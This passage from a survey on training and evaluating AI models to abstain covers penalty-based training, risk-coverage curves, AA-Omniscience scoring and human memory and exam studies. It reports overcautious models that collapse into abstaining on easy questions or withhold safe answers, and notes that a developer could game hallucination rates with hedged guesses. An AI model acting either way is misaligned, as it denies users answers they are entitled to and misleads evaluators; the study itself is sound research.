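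This can happen because a model that ignores the stated penalty is rewarded, on average, as if the penalty were always 3.6. It can learn a good policy for that average before it learns to use the stated penalty, and using it then adds less to the reward. Moon's OLMo 3 model, trained on stated thresholds, had similar trouble applying thresholds it hadn't seen.

The alternative is to train only for accuracy and withhold low-confidence answers afterwards. Zhang and colleagues compared this with abstention training by R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, a 2026 method that adjusts how strongly it rewards abstention during training. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. The table shows average error rates on answered questions, and all methods in a row answer the same share of questions. The confidence cut-offs use a probe of the model's activations.

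| Abstention training | Its error rate | Cut-off on the original model | Cut-off on an accuracy-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a cut-off applied to a model with no extra training. TruthRL did better than the cut-off, but mainly because it had become better at answering. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a method withholds 300 answers, 255 of which are wrong. That leaves 145 errors in 700 answers, or 20.7%. If training also corrects 35 of those errors, the error rate drops to 15.7% with no improvement in the choice of what to withhold. TruthRL gained about 5 points in this way. The original model had been wrong on 84% of the questions TruthRL abstained on, the same share as for those withheld by a cut-off on semantic entropy.

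TruthRL lost its advantage once the model used with the cut-off was also trained for accuracy. The cut-off scored higher in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average, across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining. Its lead came from Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers, and it was slightly behind on the other two models.

The cut-off is much easier to adjust. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which should put the threshold at 25%, 50% and 75%. In eight of nine settings, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points. In a separate series on one model, coverage was almost complete at a reward of −1, dropped sharply at −0.9 and changed little from there to 0.

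One likely cause is the training algorithm, GRPO, which divides each response's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. For example, suppose a group has four abstentions and one wrong answer that scores −1. If each abstention scores 0, GRPO converts the wrong answer's score to −2 and each abstention's to +0.5. If each abstention scores −0.9, the results are the same, because the division removes the size of the difference. The abstention reward has a graded effect only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant of GRPO without this division, and their penalties had a clearer effect. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Wei and colleagues used the standard algorithm and still saw coverage fall from 85% to 66% over the same three rewards.

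An outside cut-off therefore looks like the better default, especially for operators whose users have different error penalties. The strongest case for training at a fixed penalty is Mohamadi and colleagues' result at L = 10, where stated confidence was too coarse to support a high threshold. They didn't test a probe on those problems.

Models trained for different penalties can also be used in sequence, so that when one abstains, a less cautious one tries the problem. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each mathematics problem to the L = 10 model first, then to the models trained at L = 5, 2 and 1 in turn until one answered. The sequence got 88.5% of the problems right and 6.9% wrong, about the same as the L = 1 model alone.

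### Collapse to always abstaining

Penalties can also teach a model to stop answering altogether. Suppose the penalty L is 3, and the model is right 95% of the time on the easy half of its training questions and 20% of the time on the hard half. Answering earns an average of 0.8 points on an easy question and loses an average of 2.2 on a hard one, so answering every question loses an average of 0.7. Ideally, the model would answer only the easy half and average 0.4 points across all questions. But if training first changes the model's general tendency to answer, the losses outweigh the gains and the model abstains more on both easy and hard questions.

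Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why the model may then get stuck. Let s be the probability of answering a question and v its log-odds. The force that training exerts on v is

s(1 − s) × [m − β(v − v₀)],

where m is the average reward for answering and v₀ is the value of v in the original model. The term with β comes from the KL penalty, a standard addition to the reward that discourages a model from drifting away from its starting point. Both parts are multiplied by s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. The reward for answering and the pull back towards the original model therefore fade together. In practical terms, nearly every group of responses consists only of abstentions, so there is nothing to compare.

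When Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, the model nearly stopped answering even the easy ones. They tracked 500 easy questions that were not in the training data. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, although the model still got 94% to 97% of them right when forced to answer. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model began abstaining just as fast and started answering again only after more than 6,000 steps.

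The average reward can improve during training even as the model collapses into abstaining on every question. In the example with L = 3, it would rise from −0.7 to 0 as the model stopped answering. To detect a collapse, developers have to track coverage on questions the model can answer, and sometimes force it to answer them.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, also found that the average reward at the start of training matters. They trained models with a fixed reward for a response that no one checks, such as "I don't know", and a larger reward for a correct answer. In their experiments, which included school mathematics, no model collapsed if the average reward for its attempts initially exceeded the fixed reward. Some models that started slightly below that level recovered because training made their attempts more successful.

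But a poor start doesn't always lead to collapse. In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiment, the model trained for accuracy would lose points by answering everything at a penalty of L = 10, yet the model trained with that penalty still answered 66% of the problems. Che and colleagues' models had to choose between answering and abstaining with their first token, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues' models could work on a problem first, which may have helped them tell easy problems from hard ones.

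Near-total abstention can also be correct. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on medical questions with a penalty of L = 10, it abstained on 99.6% of them. The threshold for answering was 91%, but the most accurate model trained at a lower penalty got only 87% of its answers right.

To fix this, Che and colleagues make the model answer every training question and report its confidence, and apply the threshold only when the model is in use. Their method resembles RLCR but gives correctness twice the weight. RLCR's expected reward, p², is almost flat near p = 0, so a model gains little reward for starting to improve answers that are nearly always wrong. Doubling the weight removes the flat region. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69% on the mixture that had caused the collapse. They used a probe to read confidence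 from the model's activations and did not test confidence stated in words.

### Abstaining too often

A model can abstain too often without collapsing. Mohamadi and colleagues' accuracy-trained model solved one logic puzzle on every attempt. On the same puzzle, the L = 10 model abstained 72% of the time and never gave a wrong answer. It was almost certainly withholding answers that were safe to give, even at a 91% threshold.

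Several methods try to prevent this by changing the reward for abstaining. *Abstain-R1* deducts a point for "I don't know" on an answerable question but nothing for a wrong answer, so guessing on these questions always scores better than abstaining, however unsure the model is. It rewards abstention only on unanswerable questions, so the model learns to recognize those questions rather than gaps in its own knowledge.

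*TIAR* (2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of each question. The reward is +1 if all the model's sampled attempts fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. A right answer still gets +1 and a wrong answer −1. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, gives a reward of 1 − p for abstaining, where p is an earlier estimate of the model's chance of success. It then adjusts this reward if the model abstains too much or too little overall.

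Before that adjustment, both schemes still set the threshold at 50%, where answering and abstaining have the same average reward. With an 80% chance of success, *TIAR* gives an average reward of 0.6 for answering and −0.6 for abstaining, while the search method gives 0.8 and 0.2. These rewards can discourage needless abstention on easy questions, but someone who needs a 90% threshold would have to change them.

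### Phrases of doubt

Training can teach a model to sound uncertain without making it better at recognising its errors. Mohamadi and colleagues examined 44 abstentions on logic puzzles. In 59% of them, the model's stated reason was the effort or time involved, with phrases such as "This is taking too long." Only 14% identified a specific dead end in the reasoning. The explanations were similar whether the abstention prevented an error or occurred on a puzzle that less cautious models often solved, so a reader can't use them to tell the two cases apart.

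In one of Mohamadi and colleagues' examples, the accuracy-trained model writes "I think I'm stuck here" and then gives a wrong answer, although they say that such phrases never appear without a penalty. In that case at least, the model already used such a phrase, and the penalty changed whether it went on to answer.

Damani and colleagues also found that writing about uncertainty does little by itself. When they prompted the accuracy-trained HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its responses more than doubled in length, but the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank only from 37 to 34 points. The RLCR model had a gap of 9 points even without the analysis, because the reward had already improved its confidence estimates. The written analysis improved them further.

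### Unfamiliar subjects

A model trained to abstain on one subject may not abstain appropriately on others. After R-Tuning on CRAG's factual questions, Wei and colleagues' model abstained on 91.3% of a set of school mathematics problems and solved 2.4%, whereas the original model had solved 83.0%. Fine-tuning on correct CRAG answers alone also cut mathematics accuracy, to 16.3%. The R-Tuned model's abstentions may have been appropriate rather than excessive, because training had damaged its ability to solve the problems.

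TruthRL did much better, with 84.6% right, 12.7% wrong and 2.7% withheld. It also reduced errors on MuSiQue, a set of hard multi-step questions. The original Llama model got 73.0% of these wrong and 12.5% right, even with documents to consult. After TruthRL training on CRAG alone, the model got 15.9% wrong and 15.0% right, and withheld answers to the other 69.1%.

RLCR lost more of its calibration. For the model trained on HotpotQA, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 points on HotpotQA and 21 points on six other test sets. RLCR still did better than ordinary accuracy training, which had a gap of 46 points. A threshold based on the HotpotQA results would probably be wrong for other subjects.

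Mohamadi and colleagues' medical models transferred well to a new question format. They were trained on short recall questions (median length 9 words) and then tested on patient descriptions (median 114 words). At L = 5, the model answered 7% of the recall questions with 87% accuracy, and 6% of the patient descriptions with 86% accuracy. Both tests were multiple-choice medical exams, though, so this is little evidence of how well the method transfers to other subjects.

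### What OpenAI says about abstention

Developers publish less about how they train commercial models to abstain. OpenAI said in September 2025 that abstaining is part of humility, one of its core values. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says that indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than confidently giving information that may be wrong. OpenAI did not say what change in training made gpt-5-thinking-mini abstain on SimpleQA far more often than the older o4-mini.

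A preference for expressing uncertainty doesn't specify an error penalty. Models trained at L = 1 and L = 10 could both follow it, although on Mohamadi and colleagues' mathematics problems the first withheld 6% of answers and the second 34%. Mohamadi and colleagues note that the reward functions behind leading reasoning models are not public, so outsiders can't tell which penalty, if any, developers used to train them.

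## Measuring whether a system abstains well

An abstention rate is a poor measure of how well a system abstains, because it doesn't show which answers the system withheld. Suppose two systems face the same 100 questions, and each would get 60 right and 40 wrong if it answered them all. Both abstain on 30. The first withholds 27 wrong answers and 3 right ones, so it gives 57 right answers and 13 wrong ones. The second picks its 30 at random and withholds 12 wrong answers and 18 right ones, so it gives 42 right answers and 28 wrong ones. If each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 1, the first system scores 44 and the second 14.

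A system can also attempt the right number of problems but choose some of the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues' small model attempted about as many mathematics problems as it could solve, but only 79.0% of its decisions about whether to attempt a problem were correct, compared with 87.8% for a version trained by reinforcement learning.

To compare the two systems, a tester needs their forced answers, the ones they give when they are not allowed to abstain. Without those, the tester would see only that the first system was right on 81% of the questions it answered and the second on 60%, and could not tell whether the first was better at choosing when to abstain or just knew more.

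### Risk-coverage curves

If a system gives a confidence score with each answer, a tester can examine every possible cut-off at once. Suppose a system answers ten questions, and the tester sorts the answers from most to least confident. The fourth, seventh, ninth and tenth answers are wrong. The table shows what happens as the system gives more of the ten answers, starting with the most confident.

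| Answers given | Wrong so far | Error rate | Points at L = 1 | Points at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0% | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 17% | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 29% | 3 | −1 |
| 8 | 2 | 25% | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | 33% | 3 | −3 |
| 10 | 4 | 40% | 2 | −6 |

The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage. It generally rises, because the system gives its least certain answers last, but it dips whenever a right answer follows a wrong one.

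The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. For these ten answers, the area is roughly the average of the ten error rates, or 18.9%. If the four wrong answers had all come last, it would have been 11.3%, the lowest possible for a system that gets six in ten right. A random order would give 40% on average.

Comparing systems by area can lead to choosing the wrong one, because the area gives equal weight to every level of coverage, including those no one would use. Suppose a second system gets eight of the ten questions right, but its second and fifth most confident answers are wrong. Its area is 27.7%, which is worse than the first system's 18.9%. But at L = 1, the second system can score 6 points by answering everything, while the first can score at most 4. At L = 3, the first system is better, with 3 points against 2.

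Comparing systems at equal coverage avoids averaging over cut-offs that no one would use. The first system gets one question wrong and the second gets two wrong when both answer six, but the second makes fewer errors when both answer all ten. A tester who knows roughly how many questions the system has to answer should compare error rates at that coverage.

Most chatbots answer or decline without giving a usable score, so each one provides a single point instead of a curve. If one chatbot gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than another on the same questions, it is better whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. Otherwise, the tester has to decide how much an error matters.

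### AA-Omniscience

A penalty score makes that decision explicit. The best-known ranking that uses one is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently of their developers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first edition, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. The answer to one question is the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

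Models answer from memory, without search tools. The prompt asks for just the answer and tells them to be clear if they don't know it, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer." A second model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The index is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions,

so L = 1, and partly correct answers earn nothing, like abstentions. A score of 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones.

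When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above 0. Jackson and colleagues list as a limitation that a model that never answered would have come fourth, and suggest that a later version could subtract only half a point for an error. But if an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, a system that never answers really is better than one that is wrong more often than right. Halving the penalty would raise the scores by lowering the confidence needed to justify an answer from 50% to 33%.

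The choice of penalty also affects which model comes first. The next table estimates scores per 100 questions from the published figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 39 | −10 | −109 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 39 | 0 | −78 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 36 | 5 | −58 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 16 | −6 | −50 |

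Claude 4.1 Opus led the official ranking, which uses L = 1. At L = 3, the much less knowledgeable Claude 4.5 Haiku does better than Opus because Haiku gave fewer wrong answers.

### What the "hallucination rate" measures

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model, which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right:

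incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (April 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy so far, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate covers only the 43% of questions the model didn't get right, so GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrong. The other 6% were withheld answers, perhaps with a few partly correct ones. Of the answers that were either right or wrong, about 39% were wrong, which is bad but much lower than 86%.

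*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but it gives Gemini 3 Pro 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, so right and wrong answers would add up to 142% of the total. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* reports that GPT-5.5 gives 1.51 wrong answers for every right one, apparently by dividing its 86% hallucination rate by its 57% accuracy, but the true figure is about 0.65.

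Even when readers understand the rate, it is a bad target. A model that never answers has a perfect rate of 0%. The rate can also get worse when a model improves. If a model gets 79% of questions right, gets 12% wrong and abstains on 9%, its rate is 12/21, or 57%. If it then abstains on only 8% and gets 80% right, the rate rises to 12/20, or 60%.

This fault, which the penalty score does not have, affects Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. In the example, the model's contribution from the two parts would fall slightly, from 10.04 points to 10.00, because it gave more right answers and no more wrong ones.

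### Current standings

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed from the old set the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. It also changed the grader, and warns against comparing scores directly with those from the first version.

In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the first three places on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at three different reasoning settings. At the highest setting, it got 79% right and had a net score of 67, so it got about 12% wrong. The other two settings scored 65 and 64. With 3,000 questions, a score of 67 has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the order of the three settings is uncertain.

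Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, both at 4%. LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8%. It is too small to store many facts, so it probably achieves this rate mainly by declining to answer.

Gemini 4 Carbon is different because it also answers many questions correctly. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports the more precise figure of 4.2%, the lowest among models with an accuracy of at least 45%. So at most 55% of the questions went without a correct answer, and at most 2.3% of the model's replies (4.2% of 55%) were wrong. Its accuracy can't be much above 65%, or its net score would have put it in the top three. This range is narrow enough to compare the model with Claude Fable 5.2.

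| | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79% | 45% to 65% |
| Wrong | 12% | 1% to 2% |
| Withheld or partly correct | 9% | 33% to 53% |
| Score at L = 1 | 67 | 43 to 64 |
| Score at L = 3 | 43 | 38 to 61 |
| Score at L = 9 | −29 | 24 to 52 |

If an error is as bad as a right answer is good, Claude Fable 5.2 is better. If an error is nine times as bad (L = 9), Gemini 4 Carbon is clearly better, and Fable does worse than a system that never answers. About 87% of Fable's answers that were graded right or wrong are right, which is below the 90% needed to break even at this penalty, compared with at least 95% of Carbon's. Both comparisons use the same answers and change only the penalty. Fable might do better at L = 9 if the prompt stated the penalty, or if an operator withheld the answers Fable was least confident in.

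GPT-5.5's 86% comes from the old question set and Carbon's 4.2% from the new one, but the difference is far too large for the change in questions to explain. Nor have models become steadily more cautious. In September, still using the old questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, up from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. From these figures, the newer model gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong answers per 100 questions, so the two had the same index score. At L = 3, the older model would have been 3.6 points ahead.

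### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta (2025), tests how models respond to questions that may have no definite answer, whereas every question in AA-Omniscience has a known answer. It combines 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises, subjective interpretations or outdated information. A question with a false premise might ask when Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize, although she won only two.

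Success on such questions is different from abstaining well on hard but answerable ones. The right response to the Curie question is the same for every model and at almost any error penalty, because any year would be wrong. If the question is when an obscure chemist won a prize, the right response depends on what the model knows and on the penalty. A model that is 70% sure of the year should answer at L = 1 but abstain at L = 3. A model that knew every fact should never abstain on AA-Omniscience, but it should still decline to give a year for Curie's third prize.

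A model can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. It may have learned to spot faulty questions but not to detect which of the facts it recalls are unreliable. *Abstain-R1* trains only the first skill, because it rewards abstention only on unanswerable questions. Another model may abstain when it can't recall a date but accept whatever a question presupposes. A test of unanswerable questions also needs answerable ones, since a model that always abstained would otherwise get a perfect score.

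Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 leading models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason at length made them worse at it, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where this training is concentrated. One plausible cause is that the training problems nearly always have an answer, so training rarely rewards the model for pointing out that something is missing.

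The models may notice the fault anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have internal signals of whether a problem can be solved but often fail to say when it can't. If so, their weakness is in acting on that signal, much as the models in RiskEval didn't act on their own stated confidence.

The models in AbstentionBench date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the 24% should not be applied to current ones. Ling and colleagues' logic problems provide some indirect evidence from 2026. Newer models chose "Unknown" much more often when it was the correct answer, but they also chose it on many problems that had a definite answer. A test made up only of unanswerable questions would have missed those errors.

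### Graders, wording and averages

The grader has to decide whether a reply counts as an answer, and hedged replies make this difficult. The instructions for the first grader used for AA-Omniscience include a question about who devised the "fake barns" thought experiment. The correct answer is Carl Ginet. In the sample reply, the model says it doesn't know, but "it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet", and the grader has to mark this as not attempted. By the same rule, a model that says it doesn't know and then offers two wrong names loses no points, although a reader might believe one of them. A developer could therefore lower a model's hallucination rate by teaching it to put "I don't know, but" before its guesses.

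Some of the other grading instructions are hard to reconcile. If the reference answer is "100 million", then "100.2 million" is correct, but if the reference answer is "28 million", then "28.1 million" is only partly correct. A model that gives a software version as "1.5" instead of "1.5.0" gets the same mark as one that invents a version.

Grading errors matter most for the most cautious models. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate corresponds to about 43 to 69 wrong answers in 3,000 questions, so if the grader misjudged 30 replies in the same direction, the rate would change by roughly half. The same 30 errors would change Claude Fable 5.2's count of about 360 wrong answers by 8%.

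The wording of the prompt can have an even larger effect. In Moon's tests, adding one line to the prompt affected how often small models abstained far more than the stated threshold did, and asking for a short reply made them abstain less. Models taking AA-Omniscience are also told to give only the answer, so a different prompt might produce a different ranking. Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on a sample of models and found that the scores barely changed, but they used the same prompt each time, so the result doesn't show whether its wording affects the scores.

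A model can also have a good average score but be unreliable in one subject. A model that scores 40 in five equally large subjects and −20 in the sixth has an average of 30, which would mislead someone who only needs the sixth. In the first AA-Omniscience results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science but sixteenth overall. Artificial Analysis colours its chart by comparing models within each subject, so a model can have the best colour in a subject and still give more wrong answers than right ones. A hospital would need the actual health scores, and preferably a test on patient cases.

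### What an evaluation should report

At a minimum, anyone who publishes a test of abstention should give:

- The numbers of right, wrong, partly correct and withheld answers. Readers can use them to calculate the score at any error penalty, and to check it against the zero for never answering.
- The accuracy of forced answers to the same questions, including those the model withheld. This is the only direct way to measure over-abstention, and AA-Omniscience does not include it.
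- The risk-coverage curve, if the system gives a confidence score.
- Separate results for answerable and unanswerable questions, and for each subject, with margins of error.
- The full prompt, including any stated threshold, and the results with at least one other wording.
- The rule for grading hedged replies, and how often the grader agreed with people on a sample that includes them.

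## When people hold back: memory tests, exams and clinics

People answering from memory can also give their best guess or say they don't know. Psychologists measure a person's threshold by asking the same questions twice, once with the option to abstain and once without. Kumaran and colleagues tested GPT-4o in much the same way, except that the people in these experiments usually knew the penalty for an error.

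### A threshold set by payoffs

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, model how people decide whether to volunteer an answer. A person retrieves their best answer, estimates the probability that it is right, and gives it if that estimate reaches a threshold. The threshold depends on what they would gain from a right answer and lose from a wrong one.

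In this model, knowledge, confidence and threshold can each be good or bad independently of the others. An eyewitness who remembers very little can still give perfectly accurate testimony if she can tell which details she remembers correctly.

To measure all three, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students at the University of Haifa 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. Some students recalled the answers, and the others chose from five options. In the first phase, they answered every question and rated the probability that each answer was right. In the second, they could leave questions blank. They earned one shekel for each right answer and lost either one or ten for each wrong one, depending on their group. Under the formula L/(1 + L), the best thresholds for these penalties are 50% and 91%, respectively.

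Koriat and Goldsmith then found the threshold that best separated the answers each student gave from those the student withheld. When the students had to answer every question, they got 47% right by recall and 64% right when choosing from options. The table shows their results when they could abstain.

| Format | Error penalty L | Best threshold | Fitted threshold | Accuracy on answered questions | Right answers, as a share of all questions |
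|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 50% | 50% | 76% | 38% |
| Recall | 10 | 91% | 80% | 88% | 39% |
| Five options | 1 | 50% | 71% | 84% | 47% |
| Five options | 10 | 91% | 88% | 91% | 44% |

The students raised their thresholds when the penalty for errors was larger, but not by enough. Averaged over the two formats, the fitted threshold was 61% at L = 1, which was somewhat too cautious, and 84% at L = 10, which was not cautious enough. Koriat and Goldsmith's promise that nobody would have to pay for losses may have contributed to this, because it gave a student who expected to finish below zero little reason to avoid another error.

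At the severe penalty of L = 10, students needed 91% accuracy to break even. The recall group fell short and did slightly worse than if they had left every question blank, while the other group roughly reached 91% and did about as well as if they had left every question blank.

The students' decisions closely followed their confidence. A single confidence threshold for each student accounted for 92% of the choices to answer or abstain. Koriat and Goldsmith also calculated gamma, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The gamma between confidence and the decision to answer averaged 0.97 for recall and 0.93 for multiple choice. The gamma between confidence and being right averaged only 0.87 and 0.68, which correspond to AUROCs of about 0.93 and 0.84 if ties are excluded. The students relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified, presumably because they had no better guide.

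The ten models in Wang and colleagues' tests often answered when their stated confidence was well below the threshold. Their test was stricter than Koriat and Goldsmith's, though, because it took the threshold from the penalty, whereas Koriat and Goldsmith fitted it to each student's own choices. Not everyone follows their confidence as closely as students do. Goldsmith (2011), in *Quantity-Accuracy Profiles or Type-2 Signal Detection Measures?*, cites studies that sometimes found a weaker link between confidence and the decision to answer in older people, people with mental illness and people who had taken psychoactive drugs.

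### Why more accuracy costs more and more

In experiments published in 1994, Koriat and Goldsmith found that the option to abstain raised the accuracy of the answers people gave by 19 percentage points and lowered the share of all questions answered correctly by only 3. They also tried a much stronger incentive, under which a single wrong answer wiped out all of a participant's winnings. Accuracy then rose by another 15 points, but the share of questions answered correctly fell by another 13. A quarter of participants under this incentive made no errors.

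The second increase removed more correct answers because raising an already high threshold withholds answers that are more likely to be right. If confidence is calibrated, answers just below a threshold of 20% are right about one time in five, while those just below a threshold of 90% are right about nine times in ten.

Koriat and Goldsmith simulated someone whose confidence is calibrated and spread evenly from 0% to 100%. In a continuous version of that simulation, if the person answers only when their confidence is at least t, they get (1 + t)/2 of the answered questions right and (1 − t²)/2 of all questions right. Raising t from 0 to 50% increases accuracy on answered questions from 50% to 75% but lowers the share of all questions answered correctly from 50% to 37.5%. Raising t to 90% increases accuracy to 95% but lowers that share to 9.5%.

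### Questions that mislead people

A good threshold doesn't help when confidence is wrong. In their second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 30 students a mixture of ordinary questions and deceptive ones, which tend to bring a wrong answer to mind. For example, many people confidently say that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The students earned one shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer.

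| | Ordinary questions | Deceptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 31% | 32% |
| Right when forced to answer | 28% | 12% |
| Gamma between confidence and being right | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Fitted threshold | 68% | 63% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 75% | 21% |

The students used about the same threshold for both sets. Abstaining raised their accuracy by 47 percentage points on the ordinary questions but by 9 on the deceptive ones, where they lost far more money than they won.

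Difficulty doesn't explain the result, although the deceptive questions were also harder. Koriat and Goldsmith made another set by combining some of the ordinary questions with very hard ones, for which few students could think of any answer. Accuracy on this set was only 11% when students had to answer every question, but 63% when they could abstain. They knew no more of these answers than of the deceptive ones, but they could tell when they didn't know.

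The experiments also show that a person's threshold depends on how researchers measure it. With the same payoffs, the fitted threshold was 50% for recall and 71% for multiple choice. In the second experiment, it was 75% for students who took the forced test first and 56% for those who took it last, and most of the difference came from the deceptive questions. So there is no single human threshold to compare with the 77% that Kumaran and colleagues estimated for GPT-4o.

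### Exams that subtract points

Exams that penalise errors usually set the penalty so that blind guessing earns nothing on average. For a question with k options, the penalty is 1/(k − 1), which is 1 point for a true-or-false question and a quarter of a point for one with five options. Putting this penalty into L/(1 + L) gives a threshold of 1/k, the chance that a blind guess is right. A student with accurate confidence therefore never gains by leaving a blank, because their preferred option is at least as likely to be right as a random one.

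Higham (2007), in *No Special K!*, used questions from the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American university entrance exam. Some participants lost 0.25 points for an error and others lost 4, which puts the threshold for answering at 20% and 80% confidence respectively. In the first of two experiments, participants also gave their best guesses to the questions they had left blank. The usual penalty assumes that a student either knows the answer or guesses blindly. Higham found that this all-or-nothing model fitted the data less well than one in which confidence varies by degree, which means that people leave some questions blank despite having partial knowledge.

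Higham and Goldsmith disagree about how to tell a change of threshold from a change of confidence. Suppose a student volunteers an answer that she rates 80% likely to be right. After learning that she has been making many mistakes, she rates a similar answer 60% likely to be right but still volunteers it. Her confidence and her threshold may both have fallen, or she may feel as sure as before and have changed only the number she attaches to that feeling.

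Higham preferred the second explanation for the effect of feedback in one of his experiments. Goldsmith finds the first more plausible, because feedback about errors ought to make people less sure, and they might then lower their thresholds to keep answering a reasonable number of questions. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, because the experiment did not record everything Koriat and Goldsmith's method requires. The same ambiguity affects any threshold fitted to stated confidence, including a language model's.

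Students tend to leave too many blanks at these low penalties. *A Little Bias Goes a Long Way* (Arnold, Higham and Martín-Luengo, 2013) describes earlier work on three exams in a psychology course. The students withheld 25% of their answers on average, when withholding 10% would have given them the best scores. They saw their marked papers after the first two exams, but the gap hardly changed. The exams gave a small bonus for withheld answers that were right, which may have encouraged some of the caution.

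Arnold and colleagues then ran an experiment without the bonus. On each of three tests, 24 students judged whether 26 statements were true or false and marked every answer as either "go for points", worth +1 or −1, or "guess", worth nothing. On average they marked 32% of their answers as guesses, when 12% would have been best. After each test, the researchers told the students how many guesses would have been best and had them reassign answers to match. The students moved about three right answers and two wrong ones per test to "go for points". About 62% of the answers they moved were right, well above the 50% threshold, and their average score rose from 0.43 to 0.48 points per question.

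Counting every answer would have given 0.45, slightly less than 0.48. The rule that a blank never helps did not hold here because it assumes accurate confidence. The students' least certain answers must have been right less than half the time, and someone who knew this would have changed "true" to "false". The effect was small, since counting these answers, about three per test, lowered the total score by less than one point. Arnold and colleagues could calculate the best number of guesses only after marking the test, so a student could not have known it during the exam.

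### Who leaves blanks that would have been right

Dutch medical students take a 200-question progress test four times a year throughout their six-year degree. The questions are at the level of a graduating doctor, so a first-year student can't be expected to know most of the answers. Until recently, students could choose a "question mark" option worth zero points instead of answering. According to *The progress test of medicine*, the schools offered it to teach students that they cannot know everything. The penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 0.25 to 1, depending on the number of options (*Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training*).

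In 2022 the schools switched to a test without the question mark, which made it possible to check whether cautious students had been withholding good answers. Suppose two students both scored 80 on 200 true-or-false questions. The cautious one got 100 right and 20 wrong and left 80 blank, while the bold one got 120 right and 40 wrong and left 40 blank. If they have to answer every question and get half of their former blanks right, as they would by guessing, both end up with 140 right answers. If they get 60% of them right, the cautious student ends up with 148 and the bold one with 144.

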